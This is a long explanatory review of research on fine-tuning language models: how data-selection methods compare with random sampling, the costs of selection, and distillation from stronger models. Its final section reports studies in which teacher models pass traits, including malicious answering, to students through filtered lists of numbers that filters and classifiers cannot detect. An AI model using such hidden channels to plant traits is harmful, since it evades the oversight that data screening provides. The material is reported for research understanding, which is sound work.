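Papers that propose a selection method often report that a model trained on the selected subset beats one trained on the whole pool. This doesn't show that the method selects well, because a random subset might also beat the whole pool. A random sample of the same size is a fairer baseline. It takes almost no effort to draw and roughly preserves the pool's mix of tasks.

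### Five random draws

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the developers of LESS) compared selection methods with random choice on two large pools. OpenHermes 2.5 has about a million examples, mostly written by models, and WildChat supplied about 440,000 English conversations between ChatGPT and its users. The team picked 10,000 examples with each of six methods, fine-tuned two models on them, and averaged the scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. They also trained on five random draws, which show how much scores vary by chance.

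| Selection | OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | OpenHermes, Llama3-8B | WildChat, Qwen2-7B | WildChat, Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random draws (range) | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| SelectIT (a model's own grades) | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| Highest loss | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| DiverseEvol (unlike earlier picks) | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
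| ZIP (least repetitive text) | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
| Whole pool | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |

Of the 24 results for the six methods, five beat the best random draw and ten fell below the worst. A method that performed like a sixth random draw would rank first one time in six, or about four times in 24, and last equally often. Five wins is about what chance would produce, but ten losses is more than chance would explain.

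Xia and colleagues also report that no method was significantly better than random (the lowest p-value was 0.30). That test is weak evidence because it pools scores from very different benchmarks. The gap between scores of around 36% on one benchmark and 82% on another would hide a steady gain of a point or two.

The comparison was also unfair to LESS, which needs examples of a target task. The team wanted a general assistant, so they gave LESS 1,000 random examples from the pool. LESS therefore selected for data that resembled the pool as a whole, which a random sample already does.

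A simple rule that grouped similar examples into clusters and picked by length within each cluster did better. With it, Llama3 scored 56.2 and 55.5 on the two pools, higher than with any of its random draws, but Qwen2's scores stayed within the range of its random draws.

### Gains that don't carry over

*Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) used smaller pools of 15,000 to 196,000 examples and varied the conditions more. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples chosen by ChatGPT's grades, IFD, DEITA or response length. On length-corrected AlpacaEval, only DEITA consistently beat random selection. With Databricks' employee-written set, IFD was the best method at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000, so a half-size trial would have led a developer to choose the wrong method.

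They also trained on random samples that excluded every example any method had selected. These models usually did worse than all the others, so the methods do find useful examples. An ordinary random sample presumably already contains enough of them.

Selection could also cost more than it saved. The table gives Diddee and Ippolito's estimates in US dollars, for rented hardware or ChatGPT fees.

| Pool | ChatGPT grades | DEITA | IFD | Training on the whole pool |
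|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct (196,000) | 50 | 130 | 427 | 216 |
| Flan subset (88,000) | 21 | 57 | 188 | 29 |
| Alpaca (52,000) | 13 | 34 | 111 | 16 |
| Databricks (15,000) | 4 | 10 | 32 | 5 |

Selecting data with IFD cost more than training on the full dataset in all four cases, and selecting with DEITA cost more in three. The IFD figures may be too high because they assume that scoring Alpaca takes 855 minutes, while Superfiltering reports 161. At 161 minutes, scoring would still cost about $21 on the same rented machines, compared with $16 for training on the full dataset.

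### Millions of examples and a known target

Ivison and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about one method. For each of seven tests, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples selected for that test, either from a pool of 5.8 million or from a random 200,000 of those. The table gives average scores.

| Selection | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
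| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run |
| Similarity, small embedding model | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

A larger pool contains more suitable examples, but also more odd ones that a faulty score can favor. That could explain why selection by loss and IFD got worse while RDS+, which compares the model's internal representations, improved. The scores for random selection are averages of three runs and the others come from single runs, but a nine-point lead is too large to be chance.

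The team then used RDS+ to choose 326,000 examples for all seven tests together. The resulting model averaged 50.9, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection and 50.8 for training on the entire pool. More than half of the lead over random selection came from grade-school math (35.2 against 21.8), but RDS+ was slightly behind on general knowledge and on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

These results are largely consistent with the two earlier papers, neither of which tested RDS+. All three papers found IFD unreliable. The main difference is that RDS+ was given examples from the same distribution as the tests, such as eight worked problems for grade-school mathematics, while the earlier comparisons looked for generally good data. The pool was also dominated by one source, Open Orca, which supplied 4.1 million of the 5.8 million examples. A random sample of 10,000 would include only about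 two examples from LIMA. Targeted selection has more to correct in a pool like this than in one with a suitable mix.

Ivison and colleagues also tried RDS+ without examples from the tests, using difficult user requests from the Arena Hard benchmark as the target. On the same pool, the average barely fell, to 50.4. But a poorly matched target can do much worse than random selection. When they selected 939,000 examples from the newer Tülu 3 pool for Llama 3.1 8B, RDS+ with the Arena Hard target averaged 67.3, compared with 74.7 for balanced random selection and 76.1 for RDS+ with examples from the tests.

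### Coverage and difficulty

Random samples also do well when there is only one task and the pool is clean. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) compared five measures of difficulty on three sets of multiple-choice questions, fine-tuning two models on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of each set. Training on random samples was consistently competitive with training on the hardest examples, and often better.

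They suspected that hard examples come from too few parts of the dataset. To measure this, they sorted each dataset into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the full set, *P*, with its share of the selected subset, *Q*. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, in which *M* is the average of the two sets of shares:

JSD = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*)

If a dataset has two equal clusters, a subset split 60/40 between them has a divergence of 0.007 (using base-2 logarithms), and a subset taken entirely from one cluster has a divergence of 0.31. Random subsets had the lowest divergence in every case, and lower divergence went with higher accuracy (correlations of −0.71 to −0.90). But these correlations combine subsets of different sizes. Larger subsets tend to cover more and train better models, so size probably accounts for part of the relationship.

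Pandia and colleagues then selected for coverage directly. They divided the data into as many clusters as they wanted examples and took one example from each. On the question sets, this only matched random selection. They expected it to help more on a varied dataset, where a small random sample can miss whole subjects, so they repeated the test with OLMo 2 7B on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3.

| Share of the data kept | General knowledge: coverage / random | Reasoning: coverage / random | Coding: coverage / random |
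|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61.6 / 60.9 | 48.6 / 47.4 | 30.5 / 30.8 |
| 5% | 62.6 / 61.2 | 48.8 / 48.8 | 31.8 / 36.5 |
| 10% | 62.7 / 61.6 | 49.6 / 48.5 | 34.9 / 31.1 |
| 15% | 62.1 / 61.9 | 48.9 / 49.6 | 39.6 / 36.4 |
| 25% | 62.6 / 61.7 | 48.4 / 48.2 | 40.2 / 37.5 |
| 100% | 62.2 | 48.5 | 45.9 |

Selecting for coverage beat random selection in 11 of the 15 comparisons and did worse in three, but its average advantage was only 0.7 points. The stronger finding is that selecting by difficulty can fail badly when the budget is tiny. Training on the 1% of examples with the highest loss gave a reasoning score of 11.5, compared with 47.4 for a random 1%.

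Xia and colleagues had found something similar when they chose the highest-loss examples within each cluster instead of across all of OpenHermes. Llama3's average rose from 47.6 to 52.5, which was still no better than the average random draw, at 53.0, so clustering mainly offset the harm from selecting by loss.

### Data near the student's mistakes

A developer who knows where a model fails can look for data that addresses those failures. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, did this in the last phase of supervised fine-tuning for an open model with 16 billion parameters. They had already trained it on about 2.9 million examples, and chose 512,000 more as follows:

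1. The student answers a separate set of mathematics and coding problems.
2. A judge model checks each answer and, for each wrong one, describes the missing skills and the kind of training data that would help.
3. A larger model turns these descriptions into search queries and gives each a weight. The weights for each subject sum to one.
4. Each query retrieves the most similar examples from the pool, in proportion to its weight.

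Retrieval fills only half of the mathematics and coding budgets. Random examples from the same subject fill the other half, and all examples from other subjects are chosen at random. For example, if mathematics had a budget of 100,000, a query with a weight of 0.017 would retrieve 100,000 × 0.017 × ½ = 850 examples.

The comparison model was trained on 512,000 examples drawn uniformly from the same pool. Over 11 benchmarks, the model trained on the retrieved mixture averaged 74.4 and the comparison model 72.9. The retrieved-mixture model scored 3.6 points higher on the 2025 AIME contest and 3.2 higher on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, but half a point lower on the 2024 AIME. Its largest lead, 4.8 points, was in following precise instructions, which no query targeted. This may be a side effect of better examples or it may be chance, since the team reports only one run of each model. Without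 that benchmark, the average lead is 1.2 points.

The random half was meant to keep the data from narrowing to a few topics. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) gives some support for such mixtures, since choosing half the examples by score and half at random beat choosing only the highest-scoring examples in three of five instruction-tuning experiments.

### What it costs to score the pool

Most of these comparisons give each method the same number of training examples and ignore the computation used to choose them. *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented case to show why this matters. Two plans each use 100 units of computation for training, and the one with selected data produces the better model. But selection took another 20 units. If the total is limited to 100, that plan has only 80 left for training, and it still produces the better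 model only if the gain from better data exceeds the loss from less training.

The trade-off is easy to estimate for a model with *N* parameters. Scoring one token takes about 2*N* operations, and training on it takes about 6*N*. Ivison and colleagues trained for two passes, and their formula for RDS+ also charges for two scoring passes. The cost of scoring a pool of *P* examples with the student itself, measured in training examples, is therefore

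*P* × (2 × 2*N*) / (2 × 6*N*) = *P*/3

For LESS, which computes gradients at three points in training, it is *P* × (3 × 6*N*) / (2 × 6*N*) = 1.5*P*. The table shows the results of these formulas for the pool of 5.8 million and a student with 7 billion parameters.

| Plan | Cost of scoring | Examples trained on | Total, in training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS+, scored by the student | 1.94 million | 0.33 million | 2.3 million |
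| RDS+, scored by a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 0.42 million | 0.33 million | 0.7 million |
| LESS, scored by the student | 8.7 million | 0.33 million | 9.1 million |
| Whole pool, no selection | 0 | 5.8 million | 5.8 million |

The fair comparison is therefore between 326,000 examples chosen by RDS+ and 2.3 million chosen at random. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ matched random selection at roughly this point and clearly beat it when they selected more examples. The formula may overestimate the computation RDS+ requires, because RDS+ needs to read each example only once, and a single pass would halve the computation used for scoring. LESS can't save computation here, because scoring the pool takes more computation than training on it.

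Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, trained more than 600 models, counting the compute for both selection and training against one budget. Methods that need little compute, such as matching words or using a small embedding model, usually gave the best results for the compute used. By extrapolating from their curves, they estimate that selection by perplexity is worthwhile only when the trained model is about five times the size of the model doing the scoring, and selection by gradients only at about ten times. One set of gradients can also be reused for many target tasks, which reduces the compute per task. Luo and colleagues report that in these experiments gradient selection matched the best alternatives when 10 tasks shared the same gradients, and outperformed them at 20.

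### Noise, budget size and the choice of test

Selection should help more when a pool contains more bad data. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026), 10,000 selected examples beat the whole pool by the widest margin on a noisy collection of worked reasoning, 4.9 points for one model and 3.3 for another. Selection may still help when the pool is clean. *H-MSAE* (2026) reports that 50,000 examples chosen for quality and coverage from the already curated Tülu 3 mixture beat both a random 50,000 and all 939,000, at three model sizes. Both results come from the methods' own developers, and Diddee and Ippolito's experience suggests waiting for tests on other pools.

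A small training budget also favours selection, at least when the target is known. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, chose 500 to 10,000 examples for each of five tasks. Targeted methods usually beat random selection at the small end, but random selection often caught up as the budget grew. The pattern was less consistent with a newer pool. They also proved an upper limit on the advantage over random selection, which has roughly this form:

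advantage ≤ *C* × (*a* × *B*^(−1/*d*) + a term that shrinks faster + mismatch between pool and target + remaining mismatch after selection)

*B* is the number of examples chosen, *d* is the number of dimensions in the data's representation, and *C* and *a* are constants. The theorem explains less than it seems to. LESS uses 8,192 dimensions, so *B*^(−1/*d*) barely shrinks when the budget grows from 500 examples to 10,000: it is multiplied by 20^(−1/8,192), or 0.9996. If the data really varied in only ten dimensions, the factor would be 0.74. The proof also assumes a much simpler loss function than a language model's. Still, the mismatch between pool and target doesn't shrink as the budget grows, which fits the lasting advantage of RDS+ in a pool dominated by one source.

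Changing the test can reverse the result even when everything else stays the same. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* reports that IFD beat DEITA on AlpacaEval but lost to it on hard reasoning tasks. When Ivison and colleagues used IFD to choose 326,000 examples, their model scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, compared with 45.6 for RDS+ and 43.2 for balanced random selection. On SQuAD, where answers are short and come from a passage, it scored 17.0, compared with 87.9 for balanced random selection. Response length probably exaggerates both gaps, because this version of AlpacaEval doesn't correct for it and SQuAD penalises extra words even when the answer is right.

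## What does a model gain by learning from a stronger one?

Data selection is limited to the demonstrations already in a pool, and stronger models now write most of these demonstrations. How much a student model learns from a stronger one depends on the kind of distillation, the student's initial abilities and the task.

### Three kinds of distillation

| Form | Who writes the training text | What the teacher supplies | Access needed |
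|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating text | Teacher | Responses or reasoning traces | Text only |
| Matching probabilities | Teacher or people | A probability for every possible next token | Weights, or an interface that shows probabilities |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Probabilities at each token of the student's text | Usually the same |

Training a model to imitate a stronger model's text, as Alpaca's developers did, is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. A developer doesn't need an account with the stronger model's owner, since people post many chatbot conversations on the web.

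Matching probabilities uses more of the teacher's information. At each position in a text, the student trains to bring its probabilities for the next token closer to the teacher's. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *q* is the teacher's probability for a token and *p* is the student's, then

forward KL = Σ *q* × log(*q*/*p*)

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. In the invented example below, the vocabulary has three tokens, and the prompt asks for a city that has been Tanzania's capital, which has two correct answers. Neither student can match the teacher.

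| | Dodoma | Dar es Salaam | Nairobi | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Student A | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Student B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

For student A, the forward KL is 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.34) + 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.34) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.32) = 0.30. Forward KL is high mostly when a student gives too little probability to answers the teacher rates as likely, so A scores better, even though it would wrongly answer Nairobi about a third of the time. Reverse KL swaps *q* and *p*. It is high mostly when a student gives too much probability to answers the teacher rates as unlikely, so B scores better, since it is nearly always right, even though it rarely mentions Dar es Salaam. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, warn that forward KL can make a small student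 hallucinate because it does little to discourage answers the teacher rates as unlikely. They found that the best measure depends on the task.

Comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities directly requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. Proprietary services also tend to hide these probabilities, so most distillation from them trains the student to imitate sampled text. On average, this pushes the student in the same direction as minimizing forward KL, but each sample shows only one of the tokens the teacher might have chosen at each step.

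In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response, the teacher computes probabilities at every token of that response, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A version that needs fewer resources uses only the teacher's probability for the token the student chose. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that this can show that a token was a poor choice without identifying a better one. A developer who has access only to the teacher's text output can have the teacher grade the student's responses instead.

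### Why errors compound

A student trained only on the teacher's text is not trained to continue from its own mistakes. When it generates text itself, one wrong token can produce a context unlike those it trained on, where further errors are more likely.

The worst case is easy to estimate. Suppose a student has a small chance ε of going wrong at each token and never recovers. In a response of *T* tokens, a mistake at the first token spoils all *T*, a mistake at the second spoils *T* − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad tokens is then at most

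ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) ≈ ε*T*²/2

If ε is one in 10,000, this is about 0.5 bad tokens in a 100-token response and 50 in a 1,000-token response. A student that has learned to recover within five tokens would produce about ε × *T* × 5 bad tokens, or 0.05 and 0.5 for the same lengths. On-policy distillation aims to teach this recovery by giving the student guidance at the positions it actually reaches. The problem matters more for reasoning traces, which often run to thousands of tokens.

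Agarwal and colleagues tested the method with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 million to 800 million. On average, the students improved 2.1 times as much in summarisation as with earlier forms of distillation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic. The models were small and the tasks narrow. The students had also all been through supervised fine-tuning first, because the method helps little if a student can't yet generate passable text.

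The method also assumes that the teacher knows how to continue from the student's mistakes. Song and Zheng describe a mathematics experiment in which the teacher's accuracy at finishing a student's solution fell as the student's part grew longer. A model that does very well on its own may therefore give poor guidance after the student has made a mistake, when the student needs it.

### ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

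In early 2023, Alpaca and similar models seemed to show that imitating a proprietary model's text was enough to rival it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data. A broad dataset combined about 50,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. A narrow one contained about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia.

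About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. They rated around 70% of the best imitation model's responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better. However, the imitation models did not match ChatGPT's accuracy on Natural Questions.

| Imitation data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Broad imitation didn't improve general knowledge or coding either, no matter how much data the team added, but a larger base model did better on every test.

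The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, while the model trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT response to the same prompt used a list 83% of the time. One imitation model explained the difference between two machine-learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a closing summary, much as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise could easily miss the error.

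Some of the drop on Natural Questions may be due to format, because the test requires an exact short answer and the broad data taught a conversational style. The narrow data taught the right format. Its 6,000 examples could hardly have covered the facts in the test, so the gain probably came largely from knowledge LLaMA already had. But format can't explain why broad imitation left the models so far behind ChatGPT on several kinds of test. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should build better base models instead of collecting more imitation data.

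### Reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1

Two years later, distillation gave much better results. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models on about 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. About 600,000 of these were reasoning traces written by an intermediate version of R1. DeepSeek sampled several attempts at each problem, kept only the correct ones, and removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. The other 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks, and came partly from an earlier model's fine-tuning data.

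The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved. LiveCodeBench tests coding, and GPQA-Diamond tests difficult science.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
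| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

These gains are in accuracy, so a judge's preference for good style can't explain them. The smallest student beat GPT-4o at contest mathematics but was far behind it in science and coding.

DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter base model. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored about 26 points lower on AIME than the distilled version. A developer with access to a strong teacher therefore has good reason to start with distillation, though someone still has to train the teacher.

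### Why the later students did better

DeepSeek's examples average about 5,400 tokens and total roughly 4.3 billion, nearly 30 times the largest amount Gudibande and colleagues used. About three quarters of the examples are worked solutions in mathematics and code, mostly checked against known answers, whereas nobody had checked the ChatGPT conversations.

The base models had improved too. The two smallest students started from versions of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, and the Llama students were two generations newer than the original LLaMA. The 2023 paper predicted that a better base model would help more than extra imitation data, and the later results from s1 and LIMO also depended on strong pretraining.

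The tasks may matter most. A model that learns a method for solving equations from a step-by-step trace can use it on many new problems, whereas learning who won one election does little to help it answer a question about another. Even in 2023, imitation worked when the test closely matched the training data, and the models distilled from R1 were trained mostly on mathematics and code and then tested on both. The two papers are therefore compatible, but all three factors changed together, so these results don't show how much each one contributed.

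### A stronger teacher can be a worse one

In the OpenThoughts experiments, the strongest available model was not the best teacher. Song and Zheng describe a similar pattern in research on distillation during pretraining. With the student's size and training data fixed, improving the teacher helped the student up to a point, then made it worse. Giving the student more training changed which teacher was best. These pretraining results concern web text and probability matching, so they may not carry over exactly to reasoning traces.

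One explanation is that solving a problem and explaining it are different skills. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters only to explain. They gave it each problem together with the correct solution and asked for the reasoning that connects them. Its reward had two parts:

reward = how probable the student finds the correct solution after the explanation − a penalty for steps that look unlikely to a student who hasn't seen the solution

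The penalty requires each step to follow from what the student already has, so the teacher can't earn a high reward by repeating the solution.

The team then fine-tuned students on the explanations and compared them with students trained on traces from far larger models. The scores below are averages over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond.

| Student and number of examples | Traces from larger models | Explanations from the 7B teacher |
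|---|---|---|
| 7B, 1,000 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| 7B, 17,000 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| 32B, 1,000 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| 32B, 17,000 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

Most of the lead in the third row comes from four AIME questions, and the lead in the fourth row could be due to chance. Still, it is striking that a 7B teacher did at least as well as much larger ones, even for a student more than four times its size. The method works only for problems that already have solutions.

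### Traces built from the student's own attempts

Another way to suit a trace to a student is to start with what the student wrote. In October 2026, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, introduced REDIST, a method for questions that require combining facts from several supplied passages. It works as follows:

1. The student makes four attempts at each question.
2. A second model edits the best attempt to remove unsupported claims and make the connections between facts explicit. If the student's answer was wrong, this model also sees the correct answer and repairs the reasoning.
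3. A frozen copy of the student reads each version. REDIST keeps the one that makes the correct answer most probable to this reader, provided the reader also reaches that answer.
4. The student trains on the chosen traces, with extra weight on the final answers.

The team trained Qwen3-8B on questions from the MuSiQue benchmark and tested it on MuSiQue and three other benchmarks. One of the other three, QuALITY, is a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension on long texts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

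| Training | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 | 62.3 |
| Correct answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| The student's own correct traces, unedited | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 | 62.7 |
| Best rival method | 57.9 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 62.0 |
| REDIST | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 64.0 |

Training on answers alone brought a large gain on MuSiQue but none on the other three benchmarks. The edited traces helped on all four, though only slightly on QuALITY, which suggests that the student learned something more general from them. With about 1,000 questions per test, REDIST's lead over the best rival is convincing only on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The methods also differ in how heavily they weight the final answer and how often they repeat examples, so the traces may not account for the whole difference in results.

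### Longer traces or a larger model?

Reasoning traces take more computation to train on, and students that learn from them write much longer responses. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) asked whether that computation would be better spent on a larger student. They had one teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, respond to the same prompts with its reasoning switched on and off. They then trained Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on either the direct answers or the full traces.

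The table shows average scores after training on 1.3 million general examples.

| Student | Open-ended mathematics: answers / traces | General multiple choice: answers / traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7 / 22.4 | 49.6 / 43.5 |
| 1.5B | 24.1 / 43.7 | 65.2 / 65.0 |
| 3B | 39.9 / 55.4 | 72.0 / 75.6 |
| 7B | 45.0 / 66.3 | 79.1 / 84.2 |
| 14B | 53.6 / 74.7 | 82.3 / 90.4 |

Students trained on reasoning traces usually outperformed students of the same size trained on answers, and in open-ended mathematics a 3B student trained on traces beat a 14B student trained on answers. The comparison changes when the computation is equal. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7B student trained on answers needed only a fifth of the training computation to match a 3B student trained on traces. Students trained on traces also wrote responses 7 to 15 times as long, which adds computation every time the model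 is run.

The paper reports that traces were worth the extra computation only on open-ended tasks, and only for students with at least 7 billion parameters. But it also reports that no student trained on traces matched an answer-trained student with the same training computation. A cautious reading is that the two approaches perform about equally well for the same computation on open-ended tasks at those sizes. The largest student had 14 billion parameters, so traces could have a clearer advantage in larger ones.

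Long traces can also harm very small students. After training on 300,000 mathematics examples, the 0.5B student scored 9.2 on open-ended mathematics if the examples used traces and 14.5 if they used direct answers. On general open-ended tasks, it scored 8.2 with traces and 31.8 with direct answers. Small students often restated the problem or followed dead ends, and the 0.5B student's wrong responses were about twice as long as its right ones.

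A developer can combine answers and traces in training. Boizard and colleagues found that training on answers first and then on traces for the last 25% of examples captured most of the benefit. Shuffling the two together, with 25–50% traces, improved mathematics performance while keeping responses short. Similarly, in *NaturalThoughts*, Li and colleagues removed nearly two thirds of the traces without visible harm. Li and colleagues also added an instruction to each training prompt, either to think carefully or to answer directly, so that users could choose between accuracy and speed.

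### The cost of a demonstration

Distilled demonstrations are cheap. DeepSeek estimates that creating its fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU-hours, or about $10,000 at rental prices, which is 1.2 cents per example. Adding the $284,000 for the rest of R1's training raises this to about 37 cents, which still excludes the cost of pretraining R1's base model.

Human experts can't write nearly this many examples. DeepSeek's mathematics examples average about 6,100 tokens, or very roughly 4,500 words. If a person could write one in an hour for $15, the rate Gudibande and colleagues paid their crowd raters, 800,000 of them would cost $12 million. An expert would charge more and probably take longer.

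People also rarely write down their false starts and checks, which seem to be a large part of what makes reasoning traces useful. DeepSeek reports that student models trained on a strong teacher's outputs consistently outperformed those trained on human-written data. DeepSeek still relied on human annotators, who rewrote some early traces in a more natural style and checked what models produced from those examples. Expert demonstrations remain most valuable where no model can yet do the task or no automatic check can separate good responses from bad ones.

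### Can a student surpass its teacher?

Gudibande and colleagues expected a student's abilities to be "roughly upper-bounded" by the teacher's. None of R1's students in the table above matched R1 on any of the four tests. But several methods add something to the teacher's ordinary responses, and students have sometimes done better than their teachers as a result.

The simplest addition is a check on the answers. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME questions in a typical single attempt, but 90% at least once in 64 attempts. A dataset that keeps only correct attempts can therefore include correct solutions to problems the teacher usually gets wrong. R1's own development seems to show a small effect of this kind. DeepSeek fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the filtered data. The resulting model solved 33.2% of hard coding problems, compared with 30.4% for the intermediate model that had written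 the traces. The two models were level on medium problems.

On-policy distillation can be combined with rewards for correct answers and can use several teachers with different strengths. Song and Zheng report that, with a method of this kind, students beat their teachers' reported scores when the models were the same size or when there were several teachers, but a student smaller than its teacher fell short.

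The teacher can be a copy of the student if it has information the student lacks. The copy might score the student's attempt using the worked solution or an error message from failed code. In another method, a stronger and a weaker small model together act as the teacher. For each possible next token, the developer subtracts the weaker model's score from the stronger model's and adds the difference to the score from the student's original version. The student then trains towards these combined scores, so it learns what made the stronger small model better, even if the student was already better than both.

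## What faults and hidden traits pass from teacher to student?

A student trained on a teacher's outputs can pick up the teacher's other traits along with the abilities the developer wants. Some are visible in the text, such as wrong answers or political opinions. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also acquire a trait from text unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning.

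### A favourite animal in a list of numbers

The basic experiment has five steps:

1. Researchers give the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter removes any response that contains something other than correctly formatted numbers.
4. A fresh copy of the same model trains on the remaining lists, without the instruction.
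5. Researchers ask this student for its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that when GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control. Training on numbers from a teacher that gave malicious answers also made a student more likely to give harmful ones, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

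Merve Hickok, an outside critic quoted in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, suspected that the filter had missed some meaningful clues. Cloud replied that even the model that generated the numbers did no better than chance at identifying the trait behind them. A later replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), supports him. A simple classifier trained to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones scored 0.53 on a measure where guessing scores 0.50.

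### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues' theoretical argument concerns a single small training step. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and learning the trait moves the teacher's weights by Δ. On unrelated data, this changes the teacher's outputs by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* gives the rate at which each output changes with each weight. The student has the same starting weights and therefore the same *J*, so *J*Δ is also the gap it has to close. If it trains to reduce the squared gap with learning rate η, its weights move by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The inner product of the two movements is

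Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η|*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's outputs on the unrelated data haven't changed. For example, a model might have two weights and output the first minus the second on unrelated data. If the trait moves the teacher's weights by (3, 1), the gap between the teacher's output and the student's is 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's weights move by (0.2, −0.2). The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the inner product of the two changes is 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is positive, so the student gets closer to the teacher overall. In a model with different starting weights, closing the same gap might move the weights in a direction unrelated to the trait.

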